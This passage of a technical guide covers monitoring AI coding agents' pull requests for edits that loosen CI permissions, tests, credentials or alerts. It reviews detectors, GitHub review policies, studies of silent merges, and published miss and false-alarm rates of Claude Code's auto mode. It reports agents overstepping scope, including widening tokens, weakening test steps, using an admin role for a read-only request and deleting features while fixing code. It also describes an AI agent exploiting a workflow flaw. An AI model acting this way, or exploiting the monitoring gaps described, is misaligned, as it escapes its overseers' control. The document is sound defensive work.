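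The model classifies the change as benign, suspicious or malicious, and gives a severity, a confidence level and the evidence. A team can choose to fail pull requests above a certain severity. The author profile has the same weakness as a list of trusted authors, because an agent that works through a senior engineer's account also gets that engineer's excellent profile.

Elastic supplies 19 malicious and four benign example diffs, and automated tests for every warning sign. The malicious examples are a reasonable test of whether the patterns match known attacks, but four benign examples are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless change in ten would pass all four about 66% of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). The examples are also hand-picked, so they don't represent the dependency updates, renamed jobs and new test steps of ordinary CI work. A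 team should run the detector on several hundred of its own past changes before letting it block anything.

Datadog has tried this on a much larger scale with BewAIre, which Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. A language model reviews nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and labels each one benign or malicious. BewAIre splits large diffs into chunks and judges each chunk separately, so a pull request with six benign chunks and one malicious chunk counts as malicious. Splitting avoids the gap that a simple length limit leaves, although BewAIre also limits the number of chunks.

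| Measure | Datadog's figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Above 99.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | Above 93.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.03% |
| False-alarm rate of early prototypes | Above 10% |

At 10,000 pull requests a week, the early rate would have produced about 1,000 false alarms, while the later rate produces about three. Lamb and colleagues credit the drop more to better instructions, exclusions for known safe patterns and months of checking alerts by hand than to newer models.

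They give no miss rate, but the balanced accuracy puts a limit on it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed. Even if BewAIre had passed every harmless change in the test, an average of 93.5% would require it to catch 87% of the malicious ones:

$$\frac{0.87 + 1.00}{2} = 0.935$$

The system missed at most about 13% of the malicious changes in the test. The test contained only hundreds of pull requests, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, since one false alarm among 999 harmless changes would be a rate of 0.1%. The 0.03% presumably comes from a larger set, perhaps the months in which Datadog ran the system without acting on its verdicts. Lamb and colleagues give no precision figure, and calculating one requires knowing how rare malicious changes are.

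BewAIre has also faced real attacks. On 27 February 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw opened a pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories to exploit a flaw in an existing workflow. According to Hamsen and colleagues, the alert arrived 33 seconds later, 16 seconds after CI had tried to run the attacker's command. The command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later worked, and the attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog's organisation-wide rules kept the attacker away from the main branch. The detector was right both times, but the damage was limited by narrow permissions.

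Malicious changes are a narrower category than environment-targeting changes. Datadog's test set includes simulated attacks that alter CI jobs or quietly widen permissions, so BewAIre may well catch some of the invoice hunks. But those hunks contain no hidden code and send no secrets anywhere, so a model that judges intent could reasonably call them careless and label them benign. Lamb and colleagues also note the reverse, that a legitimate permissions change can look just like abuse.

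According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the second AI agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows runs as a separate job and reads the coding agent's instructions, proposed output and patch. It then gives separate yes-or-no answers on whether there is a prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch. A single yes blocks everything the coding agent proposed. A failure of the detection job does the same, so an attacker can't get a change through by crashing it.

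None of the three answers covers a loosened setting, so the model would have to either label a patch that widens a token's permissions as malicious or let it through. A project can add its own instructions, such as "List every permission, trigger, secret or alert that this patch loosens, and treat an unexplained loosening as malicious." It can also add ordinary programs as extra steps, such as running zizmor on the old and new workflow files.

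By default, the detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent. If the agent widened a token's permissions because its model failed to identify the risk, the same model may miss it again when reviewing the patch. GitHub lets a project choose a different engine, which seems worth doing. The detection job runs automatically, but the line `threat-detection: false` turns it off, so that line belongs on the watch list. GitHub's guide gives no error rates.

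### Whether a loosening was wanted

An effect check can prove that a policy allows something new, but not whether anyone objects to it. AWS says that Cedar Analysis produces no false positives, which is true in the limited sense that any new access the tool reports does exist. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* leaves the decision about whether new access is acceptable to the person editing the policy, who should revise it "if you don't intend to grant new access".

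Suppose the invented company asks an agent to automate releases of the invoice program. The release job needs `contents: write`. The hunk that grants this permission could be identical to the one in the invoice diff, and the effect check would give both the same label.

The company can narrow the question by writing permissions into the authorised scope as well as filenames. If $S$ is the set of new permissions that the task allows, the part that still needs an explanation is

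$$\Delta^{+} \setminus S$$

For the publishing task, $S$ would contain only write access for the release job. If the agent adds `contents: write` to that job, the remainder is empty. If it adds the line at the top of `ci.yml` instead, the test job also gets write access, which stays in the remainder for someone to approve or refuse.

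## Routing a flagged change: block it, hold it or ask for review

The scope check flagged three hunks in the invoice diff, and the effect check labelled all three as loosenings. The invented company has five main options for handling them and the rounding fix in the same pull request.

| Response | What happens to the rounding fix | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the change | It fails with the rest of the patch | The edit could do damage before anyone reviews it |
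| Turn the change into an issue | It waits until a person applies it | The task may need the edit, but only a person should make it |
| Open the pull request with a blocking review | It waits for the reviewer | The edit can't do any harm before the merge |
| Split the sensitive edit into its own pull request | It can merge straight away | The requested change works without the edit |
| Let the edit through and record it | It merges normally | The task covers the edit, or its effect is neutral |

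### The four policies in GitHub Agentic Workflows

The `protected-files` setting in GitHub Agentic Workflows covers every response in the table except splitting. Its default used to be `blocked`, so any patch that changed a protected file failed. GitHub's *Add request_review protected-files mode for create_pull_request* (2026) added a milder policy, `request_review`, in May. GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, the current manual for workflow settings, lists this policy as the default, spelled `request-review`.

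| Policy | What GitHub does when a patch changes a protected file |
|---|---|
| `request-review` (default) | Opens the pull request with a caution notice at the top, and submits a review that requests changes |
| `blocked` | Refuses the whole patch |
| `fallback-to-issue` | Pushes the agent's branch, but opens an issue instead of a pull request |
| `allowed` | Opens the pull request normally |

A team that relied on the old default may now see pull requests that it expects GitHub to refuse. The team can restore the old behaviour by setting `blocked` explicitly.

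Under `request-review`, GitHub also withholds auto-merge, which merges a pull request once its checks pass and it has the required approvals. If a project lets agents merge pull requests, the caution notice blocks those merges too, and a person has to merge by hand. GitHub checks the current text of the pull request and its reviews for the notice, so it is sensible not to let the same agent both rewrite descriptions and merge.

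GitHub doesn't let authors formally review their own pull requests, so the blocking review fails if the bot account that submits it also opened the pull request. Auto-merge stays off in that case, but a person can still merge the change manually unless another rule prevents it.

According to GitHub, when `blocked` stops a patch, the failure report lists the protected files and includes a settings snippet that switches the policy to `fallback-to-issue`. Applying the snippet also changes the policy for every later run, so it is better to deal with the one patch first.

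With `fallback-to-issue`, the issue contains a warning, review instructions and a link for creating the pull request. If the agent was adding to an existing pull request, GitHub pushes nothing, and the issue explains how to download and apply the patch.

The `allowed` policy keeps no special record, so the company would have to write its own. A useful entry lists the task, the old and new values, the commit and the rule that allowed the edit. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

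### Edits that do damage before the merge

Holding a pull request delays only the merge, so it doesn't protect a key that has already been pushed to the agent's branch. Both `request-review` and `fallback-to-issue` can push that branch, so a patch that contains a real key should be blocked before the push.

The detection job in GitHub Agentic Workflows can refuse such a patch automatically. But according to GitHub's current reference, detection in some cases produces only a caution, including when the detection engine fails. GitHub then withholds auto-merge and requires an independent review. A team that relies on this job to keep keys out of the repository should test what happens in its own setup.

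Workflow edits can also take effect before the merge, because CI may run the edited file as soon as the pull request opens. The hold therefore has to cover the CI run as well as the merge. For pull requests from its Copilot agent, GitHub waits by default for a person to click "Approve and run workflows", though teams can turn this off. It advises checking `.github/workflows/` for changes before approving. Pull requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows also don't start CI by default, unless a team supplies a token that lets them.

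In the invoice case, whoever clicks that button gives the agent's code a token with write access, so the reviewer needs to see the `ci.yml` hunks first.

### Splitting the pull request

The invoice diff is best split. The rounding fix, its test and the new library go into one pull request, and the three unexplained edits go into another or are dropped. CI then runs on the fix with the original `ci.yml`, so the test step passes only if the tests pass.

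GitHub's reviewer guide suggests asking for a smaller pull request in several situations:

- the diff touches more than five unrelated files
- the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence
- the agent has no plan, or the description is empty
- CI is failing and the diff changes only test files

The invoice diff has five files, so the first rule would not catch it. An unexplained edit to a watched surface is a better reason to split a diff than its file count.

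`git add -p` can separate hunks within one file, but each part has to work without the other. The company should rerun the tests on the smaller pull request and repeat the scope check on both parts, since the agent may have changed something else while splitting the change. If someone wants CI to have write access, they can assign that as a separate task with its own scope.

### Making the hold binding

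On GitHub, a review that requests changes is only advice unless the branch has protection rules. An administrator first has to require reviews before merging. They can then also require approval from a code owner, a person or team listed as responsible for certain files, as GitHub's *About code owners* explains. The invented company could put these lines in its `CODEOWNERS` file:

```
/.github/      @invoice-co/platform
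/monitoring/   @invoice-co/on-call
```

Any pull request that changes `ci.yml` would then need the platform team's approval, and any that changes `alerts.yml` would need the on-call team's.

According to GitHub, the `CODEOWNERS` file must be on the branch that the pull request will merge into, so an agent can't remove a reviewer from its current pull request by editing the file. Once merged, though, the edit would apply to later pull requests. GitHub looks in `.github/`, then the top-level folder, then `docs/`, and uses the first `CODEOWNERS` file it finds. All three locations need protection, because a new file in `.github/` would override an existing one in the top-level folder.

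Several other settings close gaps in the approval rule. *Update pull request review protection*, a copy of GitHub's technical reference, describes the main ones.

| Setting | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| Dismiss approvals after a new commit | The agent adds a hunk after the reviewer has approved |
| Require someone else to approve the last push (off by default) | A person pushes the final change and approves it themselves |
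| Limit who can bypass the rules | An agent's account skips review altogether |

The first setting is especially useful with agents that push new commits in response to review comments. A reviewer might approve a clean diff and ask for one small correction, and the agent could add another workflow edit along with it.

Another gap is that owners and administrators can merge without an approving review, according to a copy of GitHub's documentation posted on DagsHub, a hosting service for data projects. The company should apply its rules to administrators too, particularly if agents work through their accounts.

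The person who assigned the task shouldn't be the only approver. If that person asked Copilot for the change, GitHub doesn't count their approval towards the required number. Other agents with their own accounts may not have this protection, in which case requiring two approvals has much the same effect.

Code-owner rules match file paths, so they also hold harmless edits to `ci.yml`. To avoid this, the company could turn its effect check into a required CI check that passes neutral edits and fails edits that loosen controls until the right person approves them. GitHub's *Governance* explains how an organisation can require such a check across many repositories. The check must keep the same name because the rule identifies it by name. The workflow that runs it must also come from a version that the pull request can't change.

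The same guide recommends that review bots only comment or request changes, so that they can't supply the missing approval. It also describes an organisation-wide switch that stops these workflows from opening pull requests, which could be useful during an incident. A repository's own setting overrides the switch, so responders should check for repositories that have one.

### How often anyone reviews these changes

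Without binding rules, many infrastructure edits by agents get no visible review. Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 pull requests opened in June and July 2025 and merged by the end of August. The AIDev v5 dataset supplied 21,855 pull requests by agents, and the MOSAIC-3M dataset supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people.

About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests in each dataset changed both application code and deployment infrastructure, such as CI files, container settings and server templates.

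These mixed pull requests tend to be larger, and size alone could delay a merge or attract a reviewer. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired each one with a pull request that changed only application code, came from the same agent, and involved the same kind of program component and the same family of programming languages. The pair also had to match on whether they changed test files. Among the pull requests that met these criteria, the researchers chose the one with the closest number of application files.

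Roughly three in ten mixed pull requests had no match of similar size and were dropped. The rest formed 687 pairs in AIDev v5 and 80 in MOSAIC-3M. The same method produced 79 pairs of pull requests by people. The table shows the share of pull requests that merged without a comment or review from anyone other than the author.

| Authors and dataset | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
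|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Agents, AIDev v5 | 47.2% | 43.1% |

Adding infrastructure made these silent merges slightly less common in AIDev v5 (p = 0.015). In MOSAIC-3M it made them more common, though the result was just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.052). An agent's edit to CI or server settings therefore doesn't reliably attract a reviewer.

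In MOSAIC-3M, agents' mixed pull requests merged silently about three times as often as people's. The study matched agents with agents and people with people, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

They compared agents and people more directly using 2,232 MOSAIC-3M pull requests of all kinds, by contributors with no formal role in the project. People's pull requests got an outside review 82.7% of the time, and agents' 63.6% of the time. After adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity, agent authorship cut the odds of review by 63.7%. Odds are the chance of a review divided by the chance of none, and the unadjusted figures give nearly the same result:

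$$\frac{0.636 / 0.364}{0.827 / 0.173} \approx \frac{1.75}{4.78} \approx 0.37$$

The share of pull requests with a review fell much less, by about 19 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from account labels, because GitHub could label an agent's bot account as an outsider even when a maintainer assigned the task.

Delay is the main drawback of holding changes. In AIDev v5, mixed pull requests took a median of 16.60 hours to merge, compared with 3.47 hours for their matches, a gap of 13.13 hours. But the median difference within pairs was 0.84 hours. The two figures can differ this much because merge times vary widely. Mixed pull requests that merged silently took a median of about half an hour, while those with a review took 49.80 hours. Few merge times fall in between, so a small shift of pull requests from one group to the other changes the overall median a lot.

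MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay, with medians of 2.21 hours for mixed pull requests and 2.93 for the others. But with only 80 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% faster to 67% slower, so the study can't rule out a substantial delay there.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that agent authorship or infrastructure edits caused these differences. Reviewers may spend longer on some changes because those changes are harder. The study also counts a merge as silent when a maintainer read the diff but left no comment. AIDev v5 was missing file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, so the study's results are weak evidence about that product. Agents and review habits may have changed since mid-2025.

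Soualhi and Suleiman recommend code-owner rules for infrastructure folders, approval by at least one person other than the author, and no auto-merge for pull requests that touch those folders. These rules would stop changes from being merged unnoticed, but the approver still has to read the change.

### What people catch when they approve one action after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read approval requests. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before each action. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automatic check that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

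Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it 937 times (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 of the commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

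The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. The 89% also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, so that has to be measured separately.

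Approving a command at a permission prompt also differs from reviewing a diff. The prompt interrupts someone who wants to get on with the task, while a pull request reviewer has set out to read the change and can take longer. The 13.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of bad hunks that reviewers catch. The drop over a session is probably more relevant, since a reviewer who gets dozens of nearly identical flags could lose attention in a similar way.

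In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts are for safe commands, so the high approval rate is partly justified, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with occasional questions about the whole task than with frequent questions about single steps.

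People also switch off prompts that annoy them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Similarly, if a flag fires too often, someone could add the file to the `exclude` list to stop it.

Automatic checks and human review can work together. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected that the role went far beyond the request. This check is similar to a scope check but happens before the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

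### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer needs four pieces of information to judge a flagged edit:

- the task in its original words, so that they can decide whether it explains the edit
- the one hunk in question, because a one-word change is easy to miss in a full diff
- its effect in plain language, since `contents: write` may mean little to a billing engineer
- the reason for the flag, which helps them recognise a false alarm

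For the wider token in the invoice diff, the notice could read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | "Fix the rounding error in invoice totals." The agreed scope was `invoice.py` and `test_invoice.py`. |
| Edit | In `.github/workflows/ci.yml`, `contents: read` becomes `contents: write`. |
| Effect | Code that runs in CI, including the code in this pull request, could push commits and create releases. At present it can only read the repository. |
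| Reason for the flag | The task doesn't mention CI access, and the invoice totals are correct without this edit. |
| Decision | Remove the edit, or name the task that needs it and say why. |

The notice leaves out the agent's own explanation, which the reviewer can look up afterwards if the reason for the change is unclear.

The other two hunks get their own notices. The effect line for the weakened test step would read, "A failing test, including the new test of invoice totals, would no longer fail the build." The one for the alert would read, "If 3% of invoices failed, nobody would get an alert. At present, the on-call engineer gets an alert when more than 1% fail."

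Both `ci.yml` notices go to the platform team, and the alert notice goes to the on-call team. A reviewer must give a written reason to approve an edit but can remove it with one click. If nobody responds, the rounding fix merges without any of the three edits.

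## Measuring false alarms and missed changes

Each notice for the invented invoice company's three flagged hunks takes a reviewer a few minutes. If a rule sends hundreds of notices about harmless edits, reviewers will soon stop reading them, and a rule that sends none may be missing the changes it is meant to catch. A team therefore has to measure both the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless changes that the rule flags) and the miss rate (the share of environment-targeting changes that it doesn't flag). Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both rates and on how common environment-targeting changes are.

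### Two meanings of "false alarm"

Under the definitions used so far, a false alarm is a flag on a change that wasn't environment-targeting. Reviewers often use the term more loosely, for any flag they didn't think was worth a look. The same flagging rule can score very differently under these two definitions.

Suppose a rule raises 100 flags. Ten are for environment-targeting changes, 40 are for harmless changes that the reviewer was glad to check, such as a write token that a release task needed, and 50 are for trivial changes such as spelling corrections. The rule's precision is 10% if the company counts only the environment-targeting changes as correct flags, and 50% if it counts every flag worth reading.

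The 10% shows how rare real problems are among the flags, and the 50% is a better guide to whether people will leave the rule on. But a team shouldn't use reviewers' clicks to decide which changes were harmless. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and going by clicks would count each of those approvals as a false alarm.

Developers also dismiss correct comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, and the developers' replies. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. They rejected 25.1% of comments about maintainability as invalid, and 31.6% because the suggestion didn't fit the project's way of working. The "invalid" group included redundant and out-of-scope comments as well as wrong ones. The study covers only comments that got a reply, about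 9% of those CodeRabbit left on code in the chosen projects, so the rejection rate for all its comments could be quite different.

Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject, with an F1 score of up to 76%. A team could filter its flags in a similar way, but the filter would learn to hide whatever reviewers tend to dismiss. If they usually dismiss flags on log-level changes, it would hide those flags even when the change is harmful.

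### How often agents change CI files

The base rate is the share of pull requests that contain an environment-targeting change. Published figures for it are hard to find, but there are better figures for how often agents touch the files a rule would watch.

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied 33,580 agent pull requests, of which 2,383 (7.1%) changed CI files. Of those 2,383, 67.77% were merged, compared with 71.80% of the other 31,197.

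Maintainers accepted about two-thirds of the pull requests that touched CI, which suggests that most such edits are legitimate. The acceptance rate doesn't prove this, because many agent pull requests merge without any visible review. A rejected pull request may also contain a good CI edit, since the maintainer may have disliked something else in the diff.

Ghaleb also found that CI runs succeeded about as often with changes to the workflow files (75.59%) as without them (74.87%). This is weak evidence that the edits were sound, because a workflow edit can make a failing run pass.

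Changes to CI configuration files made up about 1.1% of agents' file changes in Ghaleb's paper (7,817 of 711,923). The abstract gives this share as 3.25%, but that is the share for all YAML files (23,161 changes), a text format used for many kinds of settings. The 7.1% is higher because it is a share of pull requests, which often contain many files. It is the right figure for a rule that holds a whole pull request.

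Nearly all the CI changes (96.77%) were to files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, so a single path rule on `.github/workflows` would match almost every one.

The data are from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then. The rate also varies between projects. Ten projects accounted for about a third of the YAML changes, while 47% of projects had only one pull request that touched YAML. A team should count its own pull requests before relying on 7.1%.

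*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts security work in the same collection of pull requests. It classes 1,293 of 33,596 agent pull requests (3.85%) as security-related, meaning their main purpose was to prevent, detect or fix a security problem. Among closed pull requests, 61.5% of the security-related ones were merged, compared with 77.33% of the others. Many of the security-related pull requests would match rules for credentials or permissions even though their purpose was to make the software safer. Some probably changed CI files too, so the 3.85% can't be added to the 7.1%.

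Siddiq and colleagues' results also show that the accuracy of a content rule depends on its search terms. They searched titles and descriptions for security terms, checked all 2,598 matching pull requests by hand, and found that 49.8% were about security. Every match for "CVE" (a public identifier for a known flaw), "vulnerability" or "encryption" was correct, but for "patch", "compliance" and "token" the share was between 13% and 37%. A rule that searches changed lines for "token" could easily raise many false alarms too. They didn't check the roughly 31,000 pull requests that matched no term, so the filter's miss rate is unknown.

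### From error rates to review hours

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that one agent pull request in 1,000 contains an environment-targeting change. A path rule on CI files would flag about 71 of the 1,000. At best, the bad change is among them and precision is 1/71, or 1.4%. If the bad change is instead in an alert file that the rule doesn't cover, all 71 flags are false alarms.

Suppose a second check looks at those 71 changes, perhaps by comparing each edit with the task and judging its effect. It clears 90% of the harmless changes and still flags 80% of the bad ones. That leaves 7 of the 70 harmless changes and an average of 0.8 bad ones, so about 10% of the remaining 7.8 flags are right.

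The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The two checks together have a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 7 in 999, or 0.7%:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.007} \approx 0.10$$

Nine flags in ten are wrong even at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, because harmless pull requests outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1.

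If each flag takes 15 minutes to review, the path rule alone requires 17.75 hours per 1,000 pull requests. Adding the second check cuts this to just under two hours, but the company then misses one in five of the bad changes that the path rule alone would have flagged. The table shows the effect of changing the assumed base rate.

| Bad changes per 1,000 pull requests | Precision, path rule alone | Flags after second check | Precision after second check | Review hours after second check |
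|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 7.2 | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 7.8 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.0% | 10.6 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 14% | 14.1 | 57% | 3.5 |

Review hours barely change between the first two rows, but precision rises about tenfold. A team that finds only one real problem in 100 flags may therefore have a good rule and very few bad changes. In that case, tightening the rule to improve precision would mostly risk missing more bad changes. If one change in 1,000 is bad, a check that catches 80% of bad changes would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for half of its flags to be right.

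The base rate of bad changes can also shift without anyone noticing. In Qu and colleagues' paired test, Claude Code overstepped more often when the prompt didn't state the scope. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the agent was relying on the sentence that declared the scope rather than inferring the limits from the task. If so, shortening a company's task template could suddenly multiply the bad changes its agents make.

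### Auto mode's published error rates

The closest published error rates come from auto mode, the automatic check on actions in Claude Code. It checks commands before they run, not finished diffs, but both tasks involve determining whether the user authorised the change or action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage re-evaluates that action, reasoning about it before deciding.

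| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 89% of the overeager actions the first stage had caught. The 90% and 80% assumed for the invoice company's second check are therefore not unreasonably high, although judging commands may be easier or harder than judging diffs.

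The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. Nine misses in 52 actions give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set when it tuned the first stage, which could make the result better than it would be on new cases.

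In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated that as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history. A model judge could misread a task in the same way.

These rates are for single tool calls, and an agent can make dozens of calls in one session. If each harmless call has an independent 0.4% chance of a block, the chance of at least one false block in 25 calls is

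$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{25} \approx 0.095$$

Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, saw a block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce a rate that high if sessions averaged about 25 calls, so someone has to check whether the blocks were right.

### Why an independent test found far more errors

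*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services or removing stored files. Each request had an answer key that listed what the agent could touch and what it had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

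Part of the gap comes from file edits. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind. All 51 unsafe edits among them went through. In some runs the command for cancelling a job wasn't available on the test machine, so the agent edited the file that listed the jobs instead.

| Actions counted | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
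|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Leaving out the file edits lowers the miss rate by only about 11 points, so most of the difference from 17% must have another cause, most likely the choice of test cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a second job with almost the same name has to keep running. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an agent had overstepped by accident. Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates aren't directly comparable.

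The miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the rate would have been 64%. Ji and colleagues ran each request only once, with one model, and used a language model to judge whether each action was safe. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44, and changing the six disputed labels moved the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

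Precision in a test like this doesn't carry over to everyday use because it depends on the share of actions that are unsafe. In AmPermBench, 27 of auto mode's 49 blocks (55%) were correct, but more than half of the actions were unsafe. If one action in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 0.1%.

Auto mode was stricter but not much more accurate when the stakes were higher, as with requests concerning live systems or shared branches. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. A team that tells its model judge to be especially careful with CI files should check whether the instruction improves accuracy or mainly makes the judge block more changes.

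Anthropic exempts project files from auto mode's checks because people can review those edits through version control. That makes checking the diff more important. If an agent widens a token's permissions in `ci.yml`, auto mode may never check the edit itself, and the diff may be the first place anyone can see it.

### What has changed in auto mode since

Ji and colleagues tested the product as it was in April 2026. According to Anthropic's current manual, *permission modes*, edits in the working directory still skip the classifier unless they change a protected path. The protected paths include `.vscode`, `.husky` and `.claude`, but not `.github`.

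However, auto mode now has rules that apply when the agent commits or pushes its changes. By default, it blocks a workflow edit that would pass a secret to a destination that doesn't already receive it. Other default rules cover granting repository permissions, disabling CI checks, and deleting or force-passing a test that guards security. These rules could catch the wider token and the weakened test step in the invoice diff, but none of them plainly covers the higher alert threshold.

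The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, whereas Anthropic's first tests used a version running on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also strengthened the classifier after a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, and its announcement includes no new false-alarm rate. The 81.0% figure therefore no longer describes the current product, but the newer figures can't replace it because they come from different kinds of test.

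### Replaying past pull requests

Error rates depend so much on the test cases that a team has to measure its own rule on its own code. It can start by running the rule on past pull requests by agents, say the last 1,000. The set should include rejected pull requests, because they may contain the clearest examples of bad changes. Each run should use the inputs the rule would have had at the time: the original task, the authorised scope and the diff as the agent first submitted it.

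Two people should then independently label each flagged change as environment-targeting or not. Siddiq and colleagues did this for 335 of their candidates and reached a kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). If the two labellers often disagree, the team needs a clearer definition of "environment-targeting" before it changes the rule. The looser measure comes from a separate question, "Was this flag worth your time?"

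Replaying gives a good estimate of false alarms and review hours but a very poor one of misses. If one change in 1,000 is bad, the whole set might contain a single example. Collecting as many real cases as Anthropic's 52 would take about 52,000 pull requests. Checking a random sample of unflagged changes doesn't help much, because even if all 300 changes in a sample are harmless, the true rate of bad changes among unflagged ones could still be about 1%, ten times the assumed base rate.

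The number of different pull requests matters more than the number of runs. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents that repair rule violations, an automatic checker raised no false alarms in 75 runs on correct pull requests. But there were only five distinct pull requests, which the agents worked on repeatedly. With no false alarms in $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is

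$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 3.9% for 75 cases and 45% for five. The 45% limit is more accurate if the checker always gives the same answer for the same code.

The study also shows why a test needs clean examples. Without the checker, three Claude models that had to review and fix those correct pull requests made unnecessary edits in 64% to 100% of runs. The strongest, Fable 5.1, deleted the new feature in five of its 25 runs. A model looking for problems will often report some that don't exist, and a judge that looks for unexplained edits may do the same.

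### Adding seeded edits

To measure misses, the team can plant bad edits in copies of harmless pull requests and count how many the rule fails to flag. This resembles mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately add small errors to a program to see whether its tests detect them. Qu and colleagues took the idea for their benchmark from mutation testing.

Each seeded edit should have a harmless counterpart that looks the same but fits its task. Otherwise, a rule that flags everything would get a perfect score.

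| Watched surface | Seeded edit in a bug fix | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The test job receives the live database's password | The task is to run a check against the live database |
| Permissions | `contents: read` becomes `contents: write` | The task is to automate releases, and the edit is in the release job |
| CI configuration | The test step gains `continue-on-error: true` | The task is to make an optional screenshot step non-blocking |
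| Monitoring | The billing alert's threshold rises from 1% to 5% | The task is to raise that threshold |

A path rule will flag both members of each pair, while a scope check should flag only the seeded one. The seeds should also vary in form, and can include renames, deletions, and edits that the agent makes in one commit and undoes in the next. Qu and colleagues accepted a run only if their benchmark had logged every channel through which an agent could overstep, because an unrecorded action can't be counted against the agent. For a test of diffs, this means saving file modes and every commit as well as the final text.

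A made-up key is safe to plant in a test change, but a scanner that reports only keys it has confirmed to work will ignore it, and the test will record a miss. Using a working key to an empty test account avoids this. The team should keep all the seeded branches in a separate copy of the repository, where nobody can merge them by mistake.

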